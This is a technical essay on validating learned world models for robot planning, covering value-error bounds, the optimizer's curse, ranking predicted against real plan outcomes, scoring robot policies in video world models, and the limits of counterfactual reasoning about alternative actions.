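The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in the predicted value of a way of acting in terms of the model's one-step error. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the robot can expect from state $s$ when acting this way, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the model's prediction of $V(s)$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the model uses the correct rewards. The one-step error $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the model's predicted probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions.

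If $P$ gives the real probabilities of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's, then

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s') - \hat P(s')\big] \hat V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s') \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

The first sum is the error from this step. Since $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, misstating the probabilities by $\varepsilon$ changes its average by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the average gap one step later. If $D$ is the largest gap in any state, then $D \le \gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and therefore

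$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same bound with an extra factor of 2, because it allows rewards between $-R$ and $R$.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards about 20 steps ahead still count substantially. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $R$ is 1, the bound is 19, which rules out almost nothing because the total reward cannot exceed 20. The one-step error would have to fall to about 0.26% to reduce the bound to 1.

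The bound is loose partly because it counts an error at every step, even on paths where the prediction has already gone wrong. The chance that no error has occurred after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Using this reduces the worst case from 19 to 9.7, which is still nearly half of the largest possible reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound that grows less than linearly with the one-step error.

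A more serious problem is that $\varepsilon$ ignores how far a prediction is from the real outcome. If a model predicts with certainty that the cup will end up 1 mm from where it really does, its one-step error is 100% because it gave the real outcome zero probability, although 1 mm rarely matters. $\varepsilon$ is also the worst error anywhere, so one badly modelled corner of the workspace makes the bound useless even if the robot never goes there.

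Averaging the error over the training data avoids the problem with the corner. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the bound then needs a second term for how much the robot's behaviour differs from the behaviour in the data, and with a planner the difference may be large. The survey also says that some methods predict fewer than ten steps ahead because error grows quadratically with the length of the prediction.

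The equation behind the lemma is more useful than the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies it repeatedly to show that the gap in value is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path the robot actually takes. An error counts only if the robot reaches the state where it occurs, and only to the extent that it changes the predicted value. Validators should therefore measure errors on the plans the planner picks.

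### Why the winning plan is overrated

Suppose 100 plans would each succeed 70% of the time, and the model's score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. The chosen plan will therefore have a predicted success rate of about 90% but an actual rate of 70%. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It happens because picking the highest score favors plans whose scores are overestimates, even if the model's errors average out to zero for every plan.

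The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans searched, from 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans to 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln L}$ for $L$ plans, which is accurate only for very large $L$ and gives 3.0 standard deviations for 100 plans.

If the plans really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true quality across plans and $\sigma$ that of the errors, both normal. The share of the lead that comes from error is then

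$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

When $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are equal, half of the lead is real. When the errors are three times as large as the real differences, 90% of the lead is error, and choosing among 100 plans improves true quality by only $0.8\tau$, compared with $2.5\tau$ for a perfect model. As a search narrows, the remaining plans become more alike, so $\tau$ shrinks, but $\sigma$ may not.

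Normally distributed errors are also rarely extreme. Suppose instead that 1% of plans exploit a "wormhole" and the model rates them as near-certain successes. A test on a few dozen random plans could easily miss the fault. But a search over 100 independent plans would include at least one wormhole plan 63% of the time, and the planner would pick it.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found signs of this kind of selection in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner minimized the distance between the encoded end state and the encoded goal. When they computed this distance from the simulator's actual images, a success scored better than a failure 94% of the time. When they computed it from predictions, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. A search four times as large lowered the predicted distance in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to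 43 with one model and rose from 27 to 34 with another, a gain that could be due to chance.

More search helps when the model is right but the planner hasn't found a good plan. To check whether the search or the model is at fault, Jia and colleagues use the planner's own model to score a plan that is known to work. If that plan scores better than every plan in the search, the search missed it. If a failed plan scores better, the model's scores are wrong. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, the known solution scored better in 17 of 20 failures, and the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the same model.

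Predicted returns can be too high for reasons other than the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for several planners in a simulated navigation task. The predictions were about 2 points too high for every planner, and the gap ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. The paper attributes this optimism to how the model learned to estimate long-term value.

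More generally, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one way of acting scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible ways of acting. It also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker version of the problem can be avoided.

### Which errors cancel

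Adding the same amount to every plan's predicted cost, or multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number, doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. Lu and colleagues therefore find the shift and rescaling that best match the predicted costs to the real ones, and call the remaining error the *decision-relevant residual*. They prove that the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best plan's by at most twice this residual. If the second-best plan's real cost exceeds the best plan's by more than that, the planner is certain to choose the best plan.

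Kim and colleagues use a similar margin, treating two actions as indistinguishable if their scores differ by no more than twice the model's error. If each score can be off by 5 points, a plan rated 82% may be worse than one rated 75%.

An error shared by all the predicted *positions*, however, may not cancel. Suppose the goal is at 10 cm, and plan A would bring the cup to 9 cm and plan B to 12 cm, so A is better. If the model places every outcome 2 cm too low, it predicts 7 cm for A and 10 cm for B, and the planner chooses B. The planner still chooses A if every prediction is 2 cm too high.

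The same reasoning shows which faults in a code will affect decisions:

| Fault | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The model puts the curtain in the same wrong place for every code | Cancels when the curtain adds the same amount to every plan's cost |
| Each code puts the curtain in a different place | Does not cancel, so the planner may choose a code for its curtain |
| Confounded logs overstate the strong grip's drop rate by 10 points and understate the weak grip's by 20 | Does not cancel, and reverses the choice |
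| Codes that record luck overrate the throw by 4 and the placement by 0.8 | Does not cancel, and reverses the choice |

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They compared many plans from one starting state. If $e_j$ is the difference between plan $j$'s predicted and real end states, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors over all the plans, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

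$$\operatorname{mean}\big(\|e_j\|^2\big) = \|\bar e\|^2 + \operatorname{mean}\big(\|e_j - \bar e\|^2\big)$$

The first part is common to all the plans. The second measures how badly the model predicts the *differences* between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of plans more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment on two tasks with another model, correcting the common part helped more, so correcting the smaller part is not always better.

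This helps explain why better predictions often fail to produce better plans. Lu and colleagues trained several world models further, which reduced prediction error in all 18 configurations they tried. In two of these, the error fell by 23%, but the better predictions closed different shares of the gap between choosing plans with the model's predictions and choosing them with the real outcomes, 57% in the first and 8% in the second. The decision-relevant residual fell by 19% in the first and 3% in the second. Across all 18 configurations, the reduction in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error.

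They also tried averaging the scores of three separately trained models, with a penalty for plans that the models scored differently. This improved the choice of plan in 12 of 18 configurations and raised success on Push-T from 89.6% to 92.0%. Averaging cancels only errors the models do not share, and models trained with the same method shared most of their errors. For example, three models trained on the same confounded grip logs would all select the same wrong grip.

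### Comparing predicted and real rankings

The natural test is to carry out each plan in a set from the same starting state and compare the real ranking with the predicted one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call the tested property *decision-metric alignment*. A model has it if, for every pair of plans, it predicts a lower cost for the plan whose real cost is lower, even if the predicted costs are inaccurate.

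They measure it with two rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings:

- **Plan-Real Spearman** uses random plans. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they draw 64 plans, score them with the model, run them in a simulator, correlate the two rankings, and average the results.
- **CEM-stage Spearman** repeats the measurement during a cross-entropy search, using the plans at the start, halfway through, and the best 30 at the end.

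The table shows results on Push-T after a short training run. "Plain" is LeWorldModel, and the next two versions add training signals. One learns to recover the action from consecutive encodings, and the other also learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state and the goal. The last version lacks the term that keeps encodings from becoming nearly identical.

| Version | Random plans (Plan-Real) | Start of search | Halfway | Best 30 at the end | Planning success |
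|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49% |
| Recovers actions | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64% |
| Recovers actions and uses the goal | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 93% |
| Nearly identical encodings | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 2% |

Linear probes recovered the state and the action about equally well across the first three versions, although those versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A model can evidently encode the right information in a way that makes distance to the goal a poor guide for planning.

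Agreement fell in every working version as the search narrowed, and was near zero by the end. A shrinking $\tau$ would produce this pattern. The loss of agreement did little harm to the version with 93% success, presumably because nearly all of its last 30 plans were good and their order no longer mattered. If one of the 30 had knocked over a glass, the model's ranking would not have helped to avoid that plan. A validator should therefore check the actual outcomes of the final plans as well as their ranking.

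The second and third versions had almost the same agreement on random plans, but one succeeded far more often. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Its full method had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the simulator. A simpler variant reached 0.88 but succeeded 7.8 points less often. Rank agreement is good for exposing hopeless models, such as the plain baseline in that paper, which scored −0.02, but less good for choosing between decent ones. It also fails when most plans have the same result. On a cube-moving task, Wang and colleagues found sets in which 63 of 64 random plans never moved the cube.

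They also derive a condition under which the model must rank two plans correctly. Suppose the encoding stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted end state is off by at most $\varepsilon$. If plan $i$ has the lower real cost $c_i$, the model is certain to prefer it to plan $j$ when

$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\varepsilon$$

With factors of 0.8 and 1.2 and an error of 1 cm, a plan that ends 5 cm from the goal is certain to beat only plans that end more than 10 cm away.

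All these experiments took place in simulators and used real commands instead of learned codes. The same test is easy to run with learned codes, because a laboratory can set a sequence of codes, let the decoder issue the commands, and measure where the cup ends up. The test needs to include four kinds of plan from each starting state: random plans, plans from the middle of the search, the final candidates, and a demonstration known to work. For each stage, the laboratory can then calculate the rank correlation, the average overestimate, and how much worse the planner's choice was than the best plan in the set.

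Repeating Wang and colleagues' first measurement on a robot would take 1,920 runs, or 32 hours at a minute each. A smaller version, with ten starting states and eight plans from each of three stages, would take 240 runs, or four hours. If the outcomes are partly random, each plan needs several runs, because one lucky success is weak evidence of a plan's rank.

Testing only on random plans can make a model look more accurate than it is on the plans actually chosen. Suppose the model predicts success for 41% of random plans and 40% succeed, but it predicts success for 90% of the chosen plans and 70% succeed. A test on random plans alone would show a gap of 1 percentage point and miss the 20-point gap on the chosen plans.

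Plans that pass a world model's check may not succeed more often than plans that don't. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses a world model to check plans proposed by a vision-language model. With one world model, plans that passed the check succeeded 59% of the time on a real robot, while plans carried out without passing succeeded 67% of the time. A better world model ranked a correct plan first in 71% of 42 real scenes, compared with 24% for the other model and 6% for chance. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), replacing only the world model with one trained to predict the effects of actions more faithfully raised success on a two-armed robot by an average of 8.4 points.

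The optimizer's curse applies to validators as well. Suppose a laboratory tests ten versions of a system 50 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The highest observed success rate will be about 89% on average. The laboratory needs to test the winning version in new trials before reporting its success rate.

### Scoring robot policies inside video world models

Many laboratories now use video world models to evaluate robot policies. The policy receives generated images instead of camera images, and its success rate in the generated world is used to estimate its success rate in the real one. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between the two success rates across policies as the central measure of such an evaluator.

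World models have often ranked robot policies correctly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the ranking of policies, although it had difficulty showing objects being handled realistically. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight policies and five tasks. A robotics version of the Veo video model ranked the policies accurately. For one policy, the model's predictions under new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates.

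Later work reports similar or higher figures. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real trials per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), also training the model on the robot's state raised the average within-task correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, with 90 real sessions per policy. That test was easier in one respect, because the model received each session's full sequence of commands, so the policies never had to react to a generated picture.

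Predicted success rates can correlate highly with the true rates and still be far off. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1. The Veo model's predictions were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models made the tasks look too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traced such overestimates to a baseline model that turned failed grasps into successes, most clearly where true success was low. Its own training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points in simulation. A constant offset doesn't affect the choice between two policies, but it does affect the decision about whether either is good enough to use.

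Some studies also ran few real trials. *Persistent Robot World Models* tested three policies, with five real runs per policy on each task. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The generated videos have typical faults. In one Veo video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was difficult to generate, and the videos lasted only eight seconds. The automatic judge can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its judge scored videos more leniently than people did, and that another vision-language model gave high scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

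*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder test, which is whether policies fail in the same way in a world model as in a simulator. It covers seven world models and five policies on 20 two-armed tasks. The best correlation between success rates in a world model and in the simulator was 0.60, compared with 0.94 when the simulator runs were repeated. For the stage at which policies failed, such as grasping or placing, no world model exceeded 0.10, compared with 0.90 for repeated simulator runs. The low figures may partly reflect the method, which correlates policies within each task. A correlation across tasks can be higher just because the world model reproduces which tasks are hard.

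They also looked at small changes in the scene that made a policy much less reliable. In 95% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the drop in reliability. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

Agreement on a handful of policies is therefore limited evidence that a model is safe to plan with. Success rates average over many runs, but a planner compares individual plans from one state. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a fault in the model. A planner that searches thousands of sequences is likely to do both.

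### Does success make causal validation unnecessary?

Perhaps none of the earlier tests matter if the robot completes its tasks. We can treat the codes, world model, search and decoder as one system and randomly assign each task to it or to an older system. This randomized experiment measures the effect of using the new system without assuming anything about what code 5 means. Tests of the parts can also reject a good system. For example, CLAW's codes leaked more than those of a weaker variant, but CLAW's plans succeeded far more often. Much of a model's prediction error also has no effect on its choices. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) similarly argues that a model that reconstructs images poorly may still be adequate for planning.

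This argument is correct for one fixed system doing one kind of task under the conditions of the trials. Three hundred representative trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, whatever the codes mean. Outcome trials would also have exposed several of the faults in earlier examples. For instance, they would have shown that a robot that always chose the weak grip dropped 35% of objects.

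The argument is weaker when the goal changes, as Nam and colleagues' results with changed goals in Push-T also suggest. Suppose the robot's task in every trial is to put a cup on a shelf, and the plans never use code 3. The model predicts that code 3 sets the cup down gently, but it actually opens the gripper in mid-air. The 300 successes don't test code 3, so the robot may drop and break the cup the first time it has to put one back on the table.

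*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports results for five sizes of a planning system on a simulated running task. The return fell as the error in predicted action effects grew (rank correlation −0.90), while the error in predicted rewards stayed small and nearly flat. Checking real outcomes therefore exposed a problem that was not visible in the model's reward predictions, although five related models on one task are thin evidence.

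Vakalis then made small, matched changes to the motor commands in the simulator and in three trained versions of LeWorldModel. All three encoded the runner's current speed well enough for it to be read off, but their predictions of how the changes would affect speed five steps later were worse than predicting no effect. The predicted change in the whole encoding was similar to the real one, so an ordinary measure of prediction error could have missed the fault. Five versions of another model did not fail this badly. Vakalis did not test whether the fault harmed planning, but a planner asked to reach a particular speed would depend on this prediction.

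Rare harms are also difficult, because ruling them out takes many trials. At a failure rate of 1%, a kitchen that handles 1,000 cups a day would still break ten of them daily, and bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing takes far fewer trials when the validator knows what causes the harm. Suppose a code spills hot coffee 20% of the time when a cup is full to the brim, and 1% of cups are that full. There is a 55% chance that 300 ordinary trials would include no spills. If a validator suspects that fullness matters and fills every cup to the brim, the chance of seeing at least one spill in 14 trials is 96%.

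World models can help find such conditions. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into pictures and ran a policy in the generated scenes. In these scenes, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team then reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props. A generated video can reveal a hazard worth testing, but the bottle example shows that a video without a failure is poor evidence of safety.

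The bottle example also shows why success in familiar states may not carry over to new ones. A laboratory that ran every trial at −60° would have recorded 100% success, and a thousand more trials at that angle would not have shown what happens at −80°. Someone who thought to set the same code with the bottle at several angles would have found the problem in a few dozen trials.

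## Asking what another action would have done

Suppose the robot sets code 5, the cup slips, and an engineer asks whether the robot would have held it with code 3. Randomized trials can show how often the robot holds similar cups with each code. But something hidden, perhaps a smear of grease, made this cup slip, and the engineer wants to know what would have happened with code 3 under the same conditions. People ask such questions to explain failures, find which step of a plan caused a bad result, and learn what the robot should have done instead.

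A code can pass every interventional test and still lead to wrong answers about what another action would have done. Each trial sets only one code, so no trial shows what two codes would do in the same event.

### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a robot pushes a block left or right along a table. In either direction, the block slides between 0 and 1 metre, and every distance is equally likely. Let $U$ be the distance it slides when pushed right. The distance might vary because some tables are more slippery than others. A slippery table lets the block slide far in both directions, so a left push would also have moved it by $U$. The distance might instead vary because the tables tilt slightly. A tilt that makes the block slide farther to the right makes it slide less far to the left, so a left push would have moved it by $1 - U$.

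| | Slippery tables | Tilted tables |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in trials of pushing right | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 m | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 m |
| Distances in trials of pushing left | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 m | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 m |
| The block slid 0.9 m to the right. How far would it have slid to the left? | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas to prove that even unlimited data of this kind cannot settle the question. If the block slid 0.9 m, the safest guess for the other push is 0.5 m, which is off by 0.4 m in both worlds. Any other guess is further off in one of them. The safest guess is 0.5 m whatever distance is observed, so the observation doesn't help someone who doesn't know which world they are in.

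### Why reusing a model's noise does not help

A generative world model may seem to offer a way out. Such a model turns an action $a$ and some random noise $n$ into an outcome, $T_a(n)$. An engineer could work out which noise reproduces the observed outcome $y$, keep that noise and change the action to $a'$. The answer would be

$$T_{a'}\big(T_a^{-1}(y)\big)$$

For the block, suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1 and the model learns $T_{\text{right}}(n) = n$. For pushes to the left, it could learn either $n$ or $1 - n$. Both give evenly spread distances, so both fit the data perfectly, but one gives an answer of 0.9 m and the other 0.1 m.

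*Counterfactual World Models* proves more generally that the noise can be relabelled separately for each action, for example by flipping the sign of Gaussian noise, without changing the probability the model assigns to any outcome. The answers about what another action would have done in a particular event stay the same only if the relabelling is the same for every action. A larger model or a better fit doesn't remove this ambiguity.

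Two videos generated with the same random seed but different action codes may not show the same event. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the example of a robot that grasps an object from a different direction. The object's later motion should change, but its mass and friction should not. Two equally realistic videos can imply different masses, and the difference may not be visible.

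### Replaying an episode when the rules are known

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by giving their system the true rules of its environment. Their method, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the hidden circumstances of a logged episode, then replays it under those circumstances with different actions.

They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. In their version, each tile appeared empty 90% of the time whatever was on it, so the main hidden circumstance was the layout of the level. The system was given the rules for moves and had to learn only the layouts. A model that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable puzzles, which made its estimates of how well a policy would do inaccurate. Layouts inferred from complete 50-step episodes gave accurate estimates,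 even though the agent in those episodes had moved at random. Policies trained by replaying each logged level ten times with other actions also did better than policies trained on generated levels.

An engineer with a real robot rarely knows the exact rules. Buesing and colleagues also had the advantage of training the inference on examples that included the true layouts. They warn that poor inference can attribute a bad outcome to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, which makes predictions for other actions too optimistic.

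### Adding the predicted difference

*Counterfactual World Models* replaces known rules with an assumption about physics. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be an ordinary world model's prediction of the average outcome of action $a$ in state $s$. If the robot took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the estimate for another action $a'$ is the observed outcome plus the predicted difference between the actions:

$$\hat y(a') = y + \mu(s, a') - \mu(s, a)$$

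Suppose code 2 raises an arm by 10 cm on average and code 4 by 15 cm. The robot sets code 2 with a hidden weight in the gripper, and the arm rises only 8 cm. The rule's estimate for code 4 is $8 + 15 - 10 = 13$ cm, whereas the ordinary model would still predict 15 cm.

The estimate is correct if the weight lowers the arm by 2 cm whichever code the robot sets. But a worn motor that delivers only 80% of any command would also produce the observed 8 cm. In that case, code 4 would have raised the arm by 12 cm, and the estimate would be 1 cm too high.

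The rule is wrong to the extent that the effect of changing the action differs from one event to another. The paper measures this with an interaction ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(Y(a') - Y(a)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(Y(a')\big)}$$

Here $Y(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, and both variances are over the hidden disturbances that could occur in a given state. If the predicted averages are exact, the numerator is the rule's average squared error. The denominator is the average squared error of a perfect model that ignores the observed outcome. A ratio of 0 means the rule is exact, and a ratio above 1 means ignoring the outcome would be better. The ratio is 0 on slippery tables and 4 on tilted ones. When a block on a tilted table has slid 0.9 m to the right, the rule's estimate for the other push is also 0.9 m, which is 0.8 m too far, while a guess of 0.5 m would be 0.4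 m off.

### Why separate forces and short steps help

Suppose the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's motor and a current do. Over a short step of duration $h$, the state changes as follows:

$$s_{t+h} = s_t + h\,\big[v(s_t, a) + b(s_t, \varepsilon)\big] + O(h^2)$$

The action contributes $v$ and the disturbance $\varepsilon$ contributes $b$. Changing the action doesn't change $b$, so $b$ cancels when we compare two actions. The remaining $O(h^2)$ term arises because the action moves the boat to a place where the current may be different.

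For example, suppose a hidden current is equally likely to run north or south, at 0.5 metres per second where the boat starts and 10% faster for each metre further east. Today it runs north. If the boat drifts for 2 seconds, it ends up 1 m further north. If it had motored east at 1 metre per second instead, it would have averaged 1 m east of its start, so the current would have carried it 1.1 m north. The rule uses the same 1 m drift for both actions, so it is off by 0.1 m. Over 1 second, the drifts are 0.5 m and 0.525 m, so halving the step halves the drift but cuts the error to a quarter, 0.025 m.

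*Counterfactual World Models* proves that the error shrinks at this rate under these assumptions, and that no method using the same kind of data has a faster worst-case rate. How short a step has to be depends on the system. Logged data can't determine this, because the answer depends on what two actions would do under the same disturbance.

### What the experiments found

The paper tested the rule in seven simulated systems, including a robot hand, a robot arm and an underwater vehicle. A simulator can return to a state and repeat the same disturbance with a different action. Each step had a new hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target position. The simulator drew the tested actions at random, so confounding could not explain the results.

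The world models were trained on images encoded by frozen vision networks, and their training data never included the outcome of an alternative action. A separate network, trained on frames labelled with the true physical state, converted the world models' predictions into quantities such as joint angles, which the rule then used.

The score is the share of variance explained, which is 100% for perfect answers and 0% for always predicting the overall average. The table gives results for one of the vision networks. The middle column is for a predictor that is given the true simulator and the full starting state, but not the observed outcome.

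| System | World model alone | True simulator without the outcome | World model with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38.1% | 49.1% | 85.6% |
| Ball in a cup | 41.6% | 51.1% | 94.2% |
| Reaching with an arm | 44.8% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| Carrying a glass of liquid | 42.1% | 50.6% | 94.8% |
| Underwater vehicle, with 16 times the data | 47.4% | 51.8% | 93.5% |

Across three vision networks, the rule raised explained variance on the first four systems from 38–46% to 86–96%. On the underwater vehicle, explained variance reached only 71–74% with the standard amount of data. When the researchers replaced the outcome with one from a different disturbance, explained variance on the first four systems fell to between −15% and 6%, so the gain came from information about the particular event.

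These results are good for the quantities tested, but most of them describe parts that the motors move directly. In the liquid task, for instance, the score measures the position of the glass, not whether anything spilled. The rule also works less well without labelled frames. Applied directly to the image features, it explained 73–94% of the variance on the first four systems, but only 46–53% on the underwater vehicle with the standard data, about the same as the true simulator without the outcome.

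The paper then tested *hindsight planning*, choosing the action that would have reached a goal in an event that has already happened. Each goal was one that some other action would have reached under the same disturbance. The planner chose a command, and the simulator replayed the event with that command.

| Planner | Share of events in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 9–25% |
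| True simulator without the outcome | 14–23% |
| World model with the rule | 35–69% |
| True simulator with the disturbance known | 100% |

After two more attempts at the same event, the rule's success rate was 51–97%.

A real robot can't replay an event exactly, so a correction from one attempt helps the next only if the disturbance lasts. When one fault persisted for a whole episode, carrying the correction forward raised success after three further steps from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at every step, success changed by between −4 and +6 points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points, probably because it applied the model's error for one command to a different command.

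### Where the rule fails

The interaction ratio varied enormously between kinds of disturbance and between ways of measuring the outcome:

| Case | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| A hidden weight on the robot hand | At most 0.001 |
| An offset in a motor's target, measured at the part it moves | At most 0.033 |
| A pusher that may or may not touch a block | 1.5–1.9 |
| The vehicle's pitch, measured by its cosine | 1.7 |
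| A drifting boat, measured in raw pixels | 2.1 |
| A worn motor that scales every command | About 2 |

Contact breaks the assumption of smooth change. If one command makes the pusher hit the block and another makes it miss, a small disturbance can change whether it hits. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the rule explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's motion, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%. Whether a cup slips also depends on contact, so the rule is a poor guide to whether code 3 would have held it.

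The cosine of pitch is a *folded* coordinate, in which different physical states have the same value. A disturbance that tips a level vehicle 10° nose-up gives the same cosine as one that tips it 10° nose-down, but another command could level the vehicle in one case and tilt it further in the other. The sine has different values in the two cases, and its interaction ratio was 0. Pixels also fail, because adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

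Shorter steps don't help when the motor is worn, because the rule's error shrinks no faster than the effect of the wear. In the learned version of this test, the rule scored about −12%, while the world model alone scored 41–42%.

If logged outcomes spread more widely after large commands than after small ones, that is a warning that the disturbance may be scaling the command. But an equal spread is not reassuring, because the block's distances are equally spread for both pushes even on tilted tables.

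### One situation for every candidate

Yang and colleagues derived the conditions on logged data for a planner called WhatIf, which is designed to infer the hidden situation itself. The situation has a lasting part, such as mass and friction, and a temporary part, such as a momentary disturbance. For each candidate action, the model estimates which objects would affect one another and how strongly. It then predicts what would follow each action under the same inferred situation. For example, when the robot pushes a red block into a blue one, the model infers mass and friction from how the blocks move, and uses the same values to predict what would have happened if the robot had grasped the red block instead.

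In principle, this could handle the worn motor. If the model correctly inferred that the motor delivers 80% of each command, it would predict 12 cm for code 4. But the observed 8 cm also fits a hidden weight, and if the model inferred that instead, it would predict 13 cm.

WhatIf also limits the probability that switching plans does harm. Let $J(\xi, p)$ be the total reward of plan $p$ in situation $\xi$, let $\bar p$ be the current plan, and let $\delta$ be the smallest loss that counts. The planner accepts a new plan $p$ only if

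$$\Pr_\xi\big[\,J(\xi, p) - J(\xi, \bar p) < -\delta\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

Suppose the current plan succeeds 70% of the time and a new one 80%. Switching does harm when the current plan would have worked and the new one fails. If the new plan works in every situation where the current one does, the probability of harm is 0%. If it fails only in situations where the current plan works, the probability is 20%. A model that draws a separate situation for each plan would calculate $0.7 \times 20\% = 14\%$ in either case. If the probability of harm must stay below 5%, the decision depends on how the two plans' outcomes are correlated, which trials of one plan at a time do not measure.

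The limit is relative to the robot's current plan, so that plan always passes, even if it breaks 30% of the cups.

Comparing two plans in the same situations also takes fewer simulated runs. If their rewards have a correlation of 0.9 across situations, it takes a tenth as many runs as using separate situations. Relying on shared situations is better justified here than for estimating the probability of harm, because the average difference between the plans does not depend on how their outcomes are related.

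After an attempt, WhatIf looks for the plan that would have done best in the inferred situation. If no plan would have done better than the one the robot used, a poor result was not due to the choice of action. For a retry, the model keeps the inferred mass and friction but draws a new temporary disturbance. This is sensible because the simpler rule helped little when disturbances did not last.

Besides those conditions on logged data, WhatIf assumes that a single situation, inferred correctly, applies to every action. Training encourages this with a round trip in which the model predicts the outcome of an alternative action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This can catch a model whose inferred situation depends on the action, but it can't distinguish the two worlds in the block example. A model of either world passes, because the outcome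 goes from 0.9 m to 0.9 m and back to 0.9 m on slippery tables, and from 0.9 m to 0.1 m and back to 0.9 m on tilted ones. Yang and colleagues describe simulator experiments that would test the method, but report no results.

### Codes that already contain the disturbance

Learned action codes add a difficulty of their own, because an inverse model assigns a code only after receiving the outcome. Suppose again that the robot sets code 2, which normally raises the arm by 10 cm, and a hidden weight limits the rise to 8 cm. If codes are vectors, the inverse model may label the recording with a code that means "rises 8 cm". The forward model $f$ then predicts 8 cm from the first frame $o$ and that code $z$, so $f(o, z) \approx y$, and the rule for another code $z'$ becomes

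$$y + f(o, z') - f(o, z) \approx f(o, z')$$

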